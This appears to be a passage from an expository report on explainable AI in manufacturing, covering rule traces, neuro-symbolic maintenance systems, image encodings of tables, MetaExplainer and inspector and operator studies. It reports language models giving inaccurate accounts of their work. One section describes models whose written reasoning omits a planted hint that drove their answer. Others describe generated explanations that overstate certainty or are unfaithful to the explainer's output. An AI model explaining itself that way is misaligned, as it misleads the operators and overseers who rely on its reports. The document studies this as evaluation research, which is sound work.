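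If the software generates an explanation from the rules it ran, the explanation is faithful to the system's own inference, though the rules may be wrong or outdated. An explanation that a programmer writes by hand and stores next to the code has no such guarantee. Swartout calls this canned text and gives the example of an error message saying that a patient is too young for the program. If someone later changes the temperature limit in Rule 2 but forgets to update the stored sentence, the program will apply the new limit while its explanation still gives the old one.

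A language model can put another method's output into words. *FaultExplainer* (2024) does this for the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. A statistical method learns how the plant's readings normally vary together and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. A language model then receives the readings that contributed most to the alarm and explains the fault to the operator. *FaultExplainer* tested GPT-4o and o1-preview with a list of the root causes of past faults, and again without the list to imitate a fault that had never occurred before.

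The statistical method identifies which readings are unusual, but not which one changed first. Suppose a cooling valve sticks, the reactor heats up and the pressure rises. Pressure may contribute most to the alarm even though it changed last. A language model can easily write a convincing explanation based on a pressure fault, and the operator will not see which parts the model added to the calculation. The study's abstract describes the system's explanations as "plausible", but a plausible explanation that misidentifies the fault could send the operator to the wrong valve.

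The knowledge graph for the screw-placing robot carries the same risk, because it stores Shapley values. Suppose the hole's angle has a Shapley value of −0.2 in the prediction of success. A language model might write that the screw will fail because the hole is too steep. That sentence presents a comparison with the average as a cause and implies a limit on the angle that nobody calculated. Any faults in the Shapley values would also remain, but the text would omit the numbers that might have made an engineer suspicious.

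Some designs put a check between the calculation and the text. Engineers at Argonne, an American national laboratory, built one such system, according to AIwire (2024). A diagnostic tool compares readings from the plant with a simulation of normal behaviour and gives a probability for each possible fault. A symbolic engine then checks the results against fixed rules and filters them, and a language model explains them to the operator. Such a filter could block a fault that the diagnostic tool never proposed. It would also need to check how certain the text sounds, since a language model can easily turn a 60 per cent chance of a pump fault into "the pump has failed".

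*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division, with one level responsible for making the explanation match the model and another for putting it into language for non-experts. Engineers can then test the two separately. They can check the explanation method with the kinds of tests researchers use on heat maps, then compare each statement in the text with the method's output.

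When a language model makes the diagnosis itself, there is no separate output to check its reasons against. Researchers have instead added a cue to the prompt that should influence the answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct option was always the first. The models often switched to the first option on the next question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that two newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, mentioned a planted hint in fewer than half of the cases where they used it.

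These experiments used exam-style questions rather than machine data. They show that a model's stated reasons can omit a real influence, but not that such reasons are always false. In a factory, the hidden influence could be a remark in an old maintenance log. A language model might diagnose a damaged ring because the log attributes last year's breakdown to the ring, and then cite only vibration and temperature. An engineer could test the explanation by deleting the remark and asking again, but would first have to suspect the remark. A knowledge graph does not solve this problem, because it gives the model correct facts to cite without showing which of them determined the answer.

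### What hybrid systems add

Rule-based programs give faithful explanations, but neural networks usually make better predictions. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance*, a review by Hamilton and Ali (2025), covers five years of research in settings such as commercial buildings and semiconductor plants. It finds that systems based on expert knowledge have poor accuracy, raise many false alarms and need experts to keep adjusting them. Systems that learn from data are generally more accurate, but they need large amounts of labelled data, often work badly in new environments and do not show how they reach a decision. Hamilton and Ali propose neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

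In the simplest arrangement, a neural network detects a damaged outer ring from the raw vibration signal, and Rule 2 combines this result with the temperature. The network replaces Rule 1 and the technician's analyser, but people can still inspect Rule 2. Hamilton and Ali expect such systems to trace each decision to the rules, facts and sensor patterns that led to it, which would help with audits and certification.

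Engineers can also use rules to test a network. For example, a rule might state that a machine's remaining life cannot increase unless someone has repaired it. If the network forecasts 40 days on Monday and 55 on Tuesday, the software can flag the contradiction without anyone having to interpret a heat map. The fault may lie in the network, the rule or an unlogged repair, but the engineer has a specific case to investigate.

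Hamilton and Ali are most interested in systems that use the rules during training. One common way is to turn each rule into a penalty. Let a be the network's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the outer ring is damaged, and b its confidence that the bearing is faulty. Since a bearing with a damaged ring is faulty by definition, b should be at least as high as a:

penalty = max(0, a − b)

If the network gives 0.9 for a damaged ring but only 0.4 for a faulty bearing, the penalty is 0.5. Training reduces the sum of such penalties and the ordinary prediction errors. Examples of real faults are scarce because companies usually repair machines before they fail, but the network can still learn something from the rule.

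This makes the explanation less certain, however, because the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The trained network may still break the rule on a new signal. Even a network that always obeys the rule may not have used it to produce its scores. For example, it might give high scores for both a faulty bearing and a damaged outer ring because of a background hum. The text "the bearing is faulty because its outer ring is damaged" would agree with both scores but misstate how the network produced them.

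Even in the simpler arrangement, where the network replaces Rule 1, the trace stops at the network. A technician who asks how the program concluded that the bearing needs replacing will see Rule 2, the temperature and the words "the network detected a damaged ring". Explaining how the network detected the damage means going back to heat maps and Shapley values, which have problems on signals.

The rules also need upkeep. Hamilton and Ali write that the weaknesses of knowledge-based systems include the difficulty of acquiring expert knowledge without bias and keeping it up to date. They add that hybrids are more complex to design, require expertise in several kinds of modelling and make it hard to merge the outputs of their parts. A plant that adopts a hybrid therefore needs people who can maintain the rules, people who can retrain the network, and someone to decide which to correct when the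 two disagree.

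## Two attempts to cover several data types with one system

A plant that combines cameras, sensors and written rules can end up with a heat map for one model, Shapley values for another and a rule trace for a third. Researchers have tried two ways to spare staff this mixture. One converts every input into an image so that the same explanation methods work for all of them. The other keeps several explanation methods and has software choose among them for each question.

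### Turning tables and signals into pictures

At the University of Mons in Belgium, Tojo Valisoa Andrianandrianinajohanesa and colleagues have taken the first route. UMONS's *Tojo Valisoa ANDRIANANDRIANINAJOHANESA*, the university's list of the researcher's publications, includes a 2025 conference paper on classifying product defects and predicting machine failures this way. The method has three steps:

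1. The software converts each number into a colour, so that a row of a table or a stretch of sensor readings becomes a grid of coloured cells.
2. An image network reads the grid and predicts, for example, whether a part is defective.
3. An explanation method for images produces a saliency map, and the software lays it over the original numbers.

The Mons researchers call the grid in step 1 a heat map too, but "colour grid" is a clearer name because the grid shows the data without explaining anything. After step 3, an operator sees which parameters mattered and their values, such as a mould temperature of 212 °C.

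Engineers were already turning signals into pictures, mainly because image networks were so well developed. *Image Transformation for IoT Time-Series Data* (2023), a review, describes industrial uses such as predicting the health of hard disks. Many of these systems use an encoding called the Gramian angular field. It scales each reading to between −1 and 1, treats it as the cosine of an angle φ, and fills the cell in row i and column j with

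cos(φᵢ + φⱼ)

Each cell therefore combines the readings at two moments, so a hot cell corresponds to a pair of readings. Tracing a hot cell back to a number is much easier in a colour grid, which has one cell per reading.

Even so, some evidence can't be tied to a particular place on the grid. In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out that the feature that distinguishes one signal from another, such as dominant frequency, is often hard to see in the readings over time. For example, a worn bearing may add a hum at a certain frequency throughout the recording, so a saliency map can only highlight the whole recording.

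### Four columns in two orders

The columns of a table, like the channels of an engine recording, are neighbours only because someone listed them in that order. Suppose a table has four columns, for vibration, temperature, pressure and humidity, and an image network's output depends only on vibration. By its last convolutional layer, the network has shrunk the four columns to two cells. Grad-CAM computes importance from that layer, and scores the cell on vibration's side 1 and the other 0. Stretching these scores smoothly over the four columns gives vibration 1, temperature 0.75, pressure 0.25 and humidity 0, even though temperature and pressure don't affect the output.

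| Order of the columns | Vibration | Temperature | Pressure | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, temperature, pressure, humidity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Vibration, humidity, pressure, temperature | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A technician would probably check the temperature next with the first order and the humidity with the second, though neither affects the output.

An engineer can detect this error by changing one column of the original table at a time and rerunning the network, since only changes to the vibration column would affect the result. But this check is occlusion applied to the table, and it does not need the picture.

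The order of the columns can also affect what the network learns. A filter two columns wide can combine temperature and pressure directly only if they are neighbours; otherwise, a later layer has to combine them. Arranging the columns in a square changes which ones are neighbours. *Harnessing Vision Models for Time Series Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes a forecasting system that reshapes nine variables into a 3 by 3 picture. The variable in the middle touches all eight others, whereas in a single row it would touch two.

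The abstract of the Mons work does not mention column order, but the project's later network may reduce the problem. The researchers began with convolutional networks and then designed the Heatmap Vision Tabular Transformer (HViTT), which adapts an image transformer to tables and signals. A transformer can relate distant parts of a picture as directly as neighbouring ones. It need not blur columns together if each patch covers only one, but a map with one score per patch still cannot separate columns that share a patch.

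Two other designs are relevant to this problem. Viton, Elbattah and colleagues, in *Heatmaps for visual explainability of CNN-based predictions for multivariate time series*, use a convolutional network developed for healthcare that processes each variable separately, so its filters do not mix unrelated neighbours. *VG-TIE* (2026) builds pictures of tables using principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with weighted mixtures of them, ranked by how much of the variation each captures. This ranking could supply an order that does not depend on how the spreadsheet's columns are arranged, but a hot area might then refer to a mixture of sensors, which is harder to act on than a single sensor.

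The problem is smaller for signals than for tables because one axis of the grid is time. It is reasonable to smooth a map across successive moments, but not across sensors.

### TRAFE and the meaning of a blank cell

The Mons researchers also propose a faithfulness test for HViTT called TRAFE, short for Transparency Alpha-Mask Faithfulness Evaluation. In image software, alpha is the transparency of a pixel. Judging by its name, TRAFE is probably similar to the deletion test but makes cells transparent instead of painting over them.

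A colour grid needs something of this kind because every colour in it stands for a reading. Rezaei and Liu note that most explanation methods need a baseline value to represent a missing feature, and that for images this is often a black pixel. On a wafer map, zero at least meant background. On a colour grid where black stands for the lowest reading, blacking out the oil pressure gives the network the same input as a collapse in pressure. The network's output may then change a great deal, even if it had ignored the actual pressure.

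Transparency solves this only if the network can treat a transparent cell as missing. If the software blends the cell with a black background, a reading of 0.8 at half transparency becomes 0.4, which looks the same as a real reading of 0.4. A transformer could instead leave out the whole patch containing the cell, but it might not have been trained on incomplete grids.

TRAFE is specific to HViTT, so its scores would not show whether a map from a convolutional network is more or less faithful. The Mons researchers use it to compare image explanation methods and choose one for a given industrial case. An engineer therefore still has to choose the explainer case by case, even with every input in the same form. The researchers report competitive accuracy and practical explanations in quality control and predictive maintenance, but their abstract gives no figures. To support the approach, the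 results would need to show that maps from colour grids are at least as faithful as scores computed directly on the tables.

### Castings, steel sheets and machine sounds

*Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods give physically meaningful explanations across different kinds of factory data, using three cases with public datasets.

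In the first attempt, a network sorted 7,348 photographs of pump castings into sound and defective. The researchers applied Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and occlusion. They report that Grad-CAM highlighted blowholes and cracks, while Integrated Gradients followed the outlines of the defects. Covering the defect substantially lowered the network's confidence, though they do not say by how much. This last result is the best evidence of faithfulness because it tests the network's response, while the others mainly show that the maps look right.

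In the second case, a network had to find and name ten types of defect in 2,300 photographs of steel sheets. Its boxes had an average overlap of 0.44 with those drawn by people, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size with that score share about 61 per cent of their area. The areas Grad-CAM highlighted were mostly inside the boxes drawn by people, but on some shiny sheets they also included reflections in the background. This is the most useful finding of the three cases because it gives developers a specific fault to investigate.

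The third case used machine recordings from MIMII, a collection of normal and abnormal factory sounds. Ahangar and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping frames of 64 milliseconds and calculated seven numbers for each frame, including loudness and the balance between high and low frequencies. They chose numbers that correspond to what an operator can hear. They then trained an isolation forest, a method that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, on normal sounds only. To score the seven numbers, they used SHAP instead of image explainers.

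The detector recognised 89 per cent of the abnormal sounds, but about a quarter of the sounds it flagged as abnormal were normal. Loudness and frequency balance raised the anomaly score most. In one abnormal recording, the detector flagged 74 per cent of the frames, and the average loudness was 4.1 standard deviations above normal. In a normal recording, it flagged 15 per cent of the frames, and the loudness deviated by only 0.67 standard deviations.

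Ahangar and colleagues link the abnormal recording to bearing wear, imbalance or a misaligned shaft. SHAP cannot distinguish these faults, and the dataset's labels mark sounds only as normal or abnormal. A noisy vehicle passing the microphone could also raise the loudness, and SHAP would correctly identify the loudness but not its source.

The study also gives two different rules for calling a recording abnormal. The method description requires more than 30 per cent of the frames to be anomalous, but the results use 20 per cent. The researchers set the threshold for a single frame at the value that best separated normal from abnormal recordings, so the detector needed some labelled faults even though it was trained only on healthy machines.

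All three cases followed the same procedure of training a model, running suitable explainers and comparing the results with engineering knowledge, but the explainers differed by data type. The study shows that one team can explain three kinds of model. It does not show that the explanations are equally good, because the researchers deliberately left out numerical measures of explanation quality and trials with operators.

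Sound would have been a promising case for the picture approach. A spectrogram plots time against frequency, so there is a physical reason why two cells are next to each other. Tables have no such order, and written knowledge fits even less well. Software could draw the links in a knowledge graph as a grid of filled and empty cells, but the order of the entities would be arbitrary. A saliency map over the grid also would not show which rule led from a cracked ring to an order to replace the bearing, whereas a rule trace shows this exactly. Neither Mons nor Sheffield covers rules or knowledge graphs.

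### How MetaExplainer answers a question

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) take the second route in *MetaExplainer*. Their software chooses an explanation method based on the user's question. They tested it with a model that predicts diabetes, using a table of medical data from 768 women. They intend the design for other fields and data types too, but report no industrial test.

In the first stage, a language model converts the question into a structured record. If a user asks why the predictive model predicts a raised risk of diabetes for a 60-year-old woman with a BMI of 28, the record should contain her age, her BMI, the predicted outcome and the type of explanation. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write sample questions and records, checked them, and trained a version of Llama 3 on them.

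In the second stage, the software looks up the type in the Explanation Ontology, which links types of explanation to methods that can produce them. It then runs the method on the model:

| Type | Question it answers | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why this output? | RuleXAI, which derives rules that imitate the model |
| Contrastive | Why this output and not that one? | SHAP |
| Counterfactual | What if the inputs were different? | DiCE, which searches for changed inputs |
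| Case-based | Which earlier cases support this? | ProtoDash, which selects typical examples |
| Data | What data lie behind this? | ProtoDash |

In the third stage, a language model writes the answer using the explainer's output, the question and a template for the type. It also writes a second text about the records that match the details in the question.

Chari and colleagues measured each stage separately, which makes it possible to see where the system goes wrong:

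| Stage | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Accuracy of the logical form (F1) | 59% |
| Question | Correct type of explanation | 27 of 53 |
| Explainer | Faithfulness of SHAP scores | 0.71 |
| Explainer | Fidelity of the rules to the model | 0.31 |
| Text | Relevance to the question | 66% |
| Text | Faithfulness to the explainer's output | 25% |

F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. The count of 27 follows from the published rates for each type, which vary widely. The language model recognised 11 of 12 questions that needed a rationale, but only one of 14 that needed a case-based explanation and none of the five that needed a contrastive one. If the model misidentifies the type, the question can go to the wrong explainer, which may work correctly but answer something the user did not ask.

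The lowest score is the text's 25 per cent for faithfulness. Faithfulness usually means the share of statements in an answer that the supplied material supports, so this score is a serious warning, although such automatic scores can be wrong. Chari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the texts are close to the explainers' results. Their abstract reports the 67 per cent score for how well the texts use the supplied material but omits the 25 per cent for faithfulness.

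Twenty students and researchers who work with AI also rated the system. The headline figures count neutral ratings as positive. They also count agreement with "I want to know more about what the AI did" as positive, though it may mean only that the explanation left something out. Even on this count, only a third were confident in the system, and only a third liked using it to make decisions.

### Faults that pass from the explainer to the answer

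A published example shows how a fault in one stage reaches the user. The user asks about a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18. The software correctly classifies the question as a request for a rationale and runs RuleXAI, which returns two rules: a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes, and a BMI above 37.05 means diabetes. These rules have a fidelity of 0.4, so they imitate the diabetes model poorly. They also don't cover a BMI of 35. But the language model presents them to the user as "a clear guideline".

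Chari and colleagues attribute the prediction that this man has diabetes to the rules, but the first rule would predict that he does not have it. The second text states that no record fully matches him, then summarises a group with an average age of 68. It does not mention that everyone in the data is a woman.

The same would happen with SHAP, a more familiar explainer. SHAP can give a score of zero to a reading that guarantees the output by itself, because the reading's effects cancel out on average. If the system used SHAP to answer a technician's question, it might reflect the score accurately and still wrongly tell the technician that the reading played no part in the prediction.

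The ontology can also pair a question with an explainer that does not quite answer it. Suppose a model chooses between three pump faults, and a technician asks why it diagnosed a worn seal rather than a blocked inlet. This is a contrastive question, so the software would run SHAP on the score for the seal. High temperature might add 0.3 to that score. If it also adds 0.3 to the score for the inlet, it does not help distinguish the two faults, but the software would still give it as the main reason. Subtracting the inlet's SHAP values from the seal's would reveal this. The problem does not arise when a model has only two possible outputs, as the diabetes model does.

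### One form of explanation or one way to ask

The picture approach gives every explanation the same form, so an operator who has learned to read a saliency map over a photograph can also read one over a table, and developers can maintain one set of tools. But the data must fit that form, and the operator cannot tell from the map whether a highlighted column mattered or was only next to one that did.

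MetaExplainer instead gives users a single way to access different explanation methods. A technician can ask a question in ordinary language without knowing about SHAP or DiCE. Developers can add methods without changing the data, so such a system could in principle provide an abductive explanation for a stress prediction and a rule trace for a maintenance order. This makes it better suited to knowledge-based models than the picture approach, although nobody has tested it on them.

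But a single way of asking questions can hide differences that a technician needs to know about. The system could present a proof that holds within a stated range, an estimate from 2,000 samples and a set of rules with a fidelity of 0.31 in paragraphs that sound equally certain. The choice of explainer should also depend on more than the type of question, since Grad-CAM did no better than random order for two networks on the wafers. An industrial version of the ontology would have to record how each explainer performed on the particular model, and make the software decline the question if none had passed.

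## What explanations did for inspectors and control-room operators

An explainer can pass every test on a model without helping a technician do the job better, so researchers also have to give explanations to people and record what they decide. One team did this with workers at a Siemens electronics factory, and another with control-room operators from the mining and pulp industries. A laboratory study of simulated chocolate inspection included a case that the factory experiment did not isolate, in which the AI is right but its explanation is wrong.

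### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. All 56 workers available on one shift took part, and the analysis covers 48 of them. Each worker approved or rejected 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare each photograph with one of a faultless board.

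Every worker also saw a quality score from an AI system, from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. They randomly assigned the workers to two groups. In the final sample, 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw a heat map of where a defect might be.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
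|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heat map raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. Workers with only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, while 19 of the 26 workers with the heat map did better than the AI.

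The AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards. On average, workers with only the score overruled about 13 of these correct predictions, while workers with a heat map overruled about 3. Workers with a heat map therefore made about ten fewer mistakes each, and the AI's five wrong predictions contributed little to this difference.

The evidence on overruling is therefore weaker than the percentages make it look, because all the decisions concern the same five boards. Workers with only the score accepted a wrong prediction in 15 of 110 decisions, and workers with a heat map did so in 4 of 130. Five other errors might have been harder to spot. Workers with a heat map still missed about two defects each on average, almost all of which the AI had flagged. Senoner and colleagues do not report where the heat map pointed on those boards.

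The sample was so small that excluding one worker could change the results. In the supplement to their preprint, Senoner and colleagues report excluding six workers who ran out of time, five of them in the score-only group, one who approved every board, and one in the heat-map group whose accuracy was far below the others'. If only that last worker is added back, the gain in accuracy falls to 6.3 points and the gain in defects found is no longer statistically significant. With all 56 workers included, both gains are significant.

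Defects were also unusually common, appearing on 14 per cent of the boards, about ten times the share in Renault's weld photographs. People who rarely see a defect may use a heat map differently.

### Why the heat map worked there

The Siemens software made its heat maps by comparing each photograph with photographs of faultless boards, using a standard measure of image similarity, not by applying Grad-CAM or any other method to a neural network. The score summarised the similarity, and the heat map highlighted the areas that differed. The map therefore showed roughly what the score was based on, although the researchers ran no deletion test to confirm this. A heat map for a weld-inspection network is not connected this directly to the network's answer.

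The same study also tested a neural network with Grad-CAM, though in medicine. The researchers asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, giving them either a score alone or a score with a heat map. Balanced accuracy was 79.1 per cent with the score alone and 83.8 per cent with the heat map added. Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32 to 23 per cent of the clear X-rays.

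Radiologists with a heat map overruled 50.8 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without one. The difference is small and again comes from five images. But it counts against the hypothesis that heat maps help experts catch the AI's errors, and is a reason not to assume that the Siemens result holds for Grad-CAM.

Other medical results are mixed too. Senoner and colleagues cite Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study of hospital diagnosis, in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that participants trusted the AI less because they also saw biased models. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, finds that explanations and information about uncertainty have both positive and negative effects.

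For circuit boards, the benefit did not depend on experience. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with 430 people who had never inspected boards. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 per cent in the group without AI, 81.4 per cent in the group with the score and 87.6 per cent in the group with both the score and the heat map. All three groups did worse than the AI alone, so a company could not use the heat map to replace trained inspectors with untrained ones.

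It is unclear why the heat map helped. Workers may have used it to understand and check the AI's reason, or it may simply have shown them where to look first on a crowded circuit board, which a score of 62 does not do. A separate program that circled likely defects might have helped as much, even if it had no connection to the score. The experiment did not include a group that used such a program, so its results cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

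### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) treats highlights as the kind of visual cue that psychologists have studied for decades in mammography and luggage screening. Such cues help people find the marked items, but people then often overlook items elsewhere in the image.

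The researchers simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants saw a photograph of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one was faulty. Before each photograph, a message said whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the fault's supposed location. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves, which let them control when the AI or its explanation was wrong. In a tenth of the cases, the message correctly reported a fault but the box surrounded an intact bar.

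Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The second used only the type of fault that had been hardest to see in the first:

| Case (second experiment) | Errors without box | Errors with box |
|---|---|---|
| Fault announced, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault announced, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed by the AI, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, false alarm with box | 9.5% | 6.7% |
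| No fault, none announced | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Across all the photographs, boxes reduced errors from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent and cut the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, so a factory that looked only at averages would conclude that the boxes help.

When the box was in the wrong place, people could have been right just by believing the AI's message, but more than half the time they answered that the chocolate was fine. The researchers tracked participants' eyes to find out why. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without one, and they looked at the real fault in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent. Many probably checked the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm.

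This experiment directly tests the harm an unfaithful explanation can do, because the AI's verdict was correct and only its explanation was wrong. The test was not very realistic, because the participants came from a university's volunteer pool and two thirds of the moulds had a fault. Professional inspectors might search more thoroughly, or they might rely on the boxes even more after months of seeing them in the right place. Müller and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people relied too much on cues most often when the cues were usually correct.

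### Fourteen operators and a covered forecast

Unlike inspectors, control-room operators must judge where a process is heading, with no defect to confirm their judgment. For *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (2024), Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues interviewed eight operators from a mining company and six from a paper-pulp producer. The mining operators ran flotation, which uses air bubbles to separate minerals from crushed rock, and the pulp operators ran delignification, which removes the substance that binds wood fibres. In both processes, operators see the effect of an adjustment only after a delay.

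A transformer network forecast a key value of each process. A dashboard displayed the forecast with several explanations, including a table of each sensor's contribution and a view of the past moments the network had weighted most heavily. None of the operators had seen the dashboard before. For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room.

The researchers used three measures. For subjective comparison, they revealed the explanations one at a time, and each operator said aloud what they thought each one showed, then compared them. For forward simulatability, the researchers covered a new forecast with paper, and the operator had to predict it from the explanations by pointing to a place on the paper and naming the expected rise or fall. For subjective satisfaction, the researchers asked questions throughout the session and ended with a questionnaire on a five-point scale.

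How useful the explanations seemed depended on the measure. During the comparison, operators used the table of sensor contributions to decide which sensors to examine more closely, which suggests that the table was useful. The display of past moments was mostly redundant. When the researchers covered the forecast, however, only four operators relied on the explanations to predict it. The others predicted the process in their usual way, from the sensors they normally watch. Those four had also seemed to understand the explanations better during the comparison.

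The prediction task alone would also have been misleading about the mining group. All eight operators struggled to find the information they wanted, which could have meant that they did not understand the explanations. The researchers learned only after several follow-up questions that the dashboard left out sensors these operators normally consult.

Covering a forecast has a further weakness when the people tested are experts. Suppose the process is about to fall by 2 units:

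| Model's covered forecast | Prediction from the explanation | Prediction from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 2 units (correct) | Fall of 2 units | Fall of 2 units |
| Rise of 1 unit (wrong) | Rise of 1 unit | Fall of 2 units |

When the forecast is correct, an operator who ignores the explanation gets the same result as one who understands it perfectly. Their results differ only when the forecast is wrong, and in that case the operator with the best knowledge of the process would seem to have the least understanding of the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests balance correct and incorrect forecasts.

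The study was a trial of the measures, so it reports neither the questionnaire scores nor the accuracy of the operators' predictions. Its counts are also slightly inconsistent, since it gives the four operators as two of seven and two of six, which adds up to thirteen. The study shows that operators can use an explanation to choose which sensors to examine without relying on it to predict the model's forecast, but it does not show whether explanations would help anyone run a plant better.

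### What operators need from an explanation

The operator study was part of EXPLAIN, a project with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden that ran from 2022 to 2025. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, published by ITEA, collects lessons from its eight industrial cases. One lesson is that explanations should match how operators already think about a process, often in terms of cause and effect. The missing sensors in the mining dashboard are one mismatch. Even a complete ranking of sensor contributions would not fully match that thinking, because such scores are not causal.

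The guidebook also recommends letting people explore explanations, for example by testing scenarios on a dashboard, and correct the model. Corrections are difficult because retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so an operator who reports an error may not see a result during the same shift. According to the guidebook, trust depends on explanation, but operators also need control over the AI, and it has to remain useful in their daily work.

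Its most important finding for choosing an explanation method is that operators often do not separate the AI from its explainer. Although a network makes the forecast and a separate method, such as SHAP, calculates scores for it, the operator sees both on one screen. If the scores look absurd, the operator may reject a sound forecast, much as participants in the chocolate experiment rejected correct alarms. A convincing explanation can also make a bad forecast seem credible. The guidebook advises developers to evaluate the network and the explainer separately, but operators would still see their outputs together.

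Tan and Hoffmann (2026), researchers at the engineering company ABB, write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it produces false output they cannot explain. They present this as industry experience and cite no study. If they are right, a plant could stop using a working model because its explainer occasionally fails.

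### Judging explanations by results or by faithfulness

The Siemens workers did better with heat maps, although nobody had measured how accurately the maps reflected the model's reasoning. Airbus's logic-based explanations each come with a proof, but a single explanation may list 36 loads, and nobody has shown that these explanations help engineers make better decisions.

One argument for judging explanations by task performance is that the company wants inspectors to stop defective boards, and the factory can count how many get through. A deletion score doesn't measure this directly, and it can change with the colour that replaces the missing pixels. A less faithful map may even help more. An inspector who wants to find damage quickly might reasonably prefer the maps that best matched the damage on the carpets and metal nuts, despite their poor deletion score.

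One objection is that a map that helps inspectors find damage works as a second defect detector, not as an explanation. This is harmless if they use it only to find damage, but dangerous if good results on the production line convince them that the model decides for the right reasons.

Suppose an unfaithful map highlights the cracks in castings, when the network had learned to look for the chalk around them. Inspectors find cracks faster with the map, so a trial succeeds. The factory then stops using chalk, and the network begins to pass cracked castings. By now the inspectors trust the network and look less closely at the parts it passes. A faithful map would have highlighted the chalk before the system was installed on the production line.

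Those who put faithfulness first can also point out that a trial covers only the failures that occur during it, and the Siemens trial had five. Senoner and colleagues themselves mention that dust or a change of lighting can cause new errors. To judge whether such changes will affect the model, a quality manager such as Renault's needs to know what it relies on.

Even a faithful explanation can lead to misplaced trust. An inspector may assume that any area a faithful heat map highlights is a defect, as with the lamp reflection on a weld. Only a trial with inspectors can show whether they notice such mistakes.

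The two standards therefore support different claims. A company needs a trial with inspectors to claim that they find more defects with a heat map, but if it tells a certifier that its model relies on the weld and not the background, it needs a faithfulness test, even if inspectors are satisfied with the map. For an aid on the production line, it is sensible to test faithfulness first, because these tests need no staff time and can eliminate maps that do no better than chance. A trial should then decide between the remaining explainers.

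The trial has to report errors separately for correct and misplaced boxes, as well as on average. In the second chocolate experiment, a correct box lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. If people always reacted this way, boxes would reduce missed faults overall whenever more than about 45 per cent were correctly placed. An explainer that pointed to the wrong bar half the time could therefore pass a trial judged only on total errors, even though each wrong box made inspectors more likely to miss a fault.
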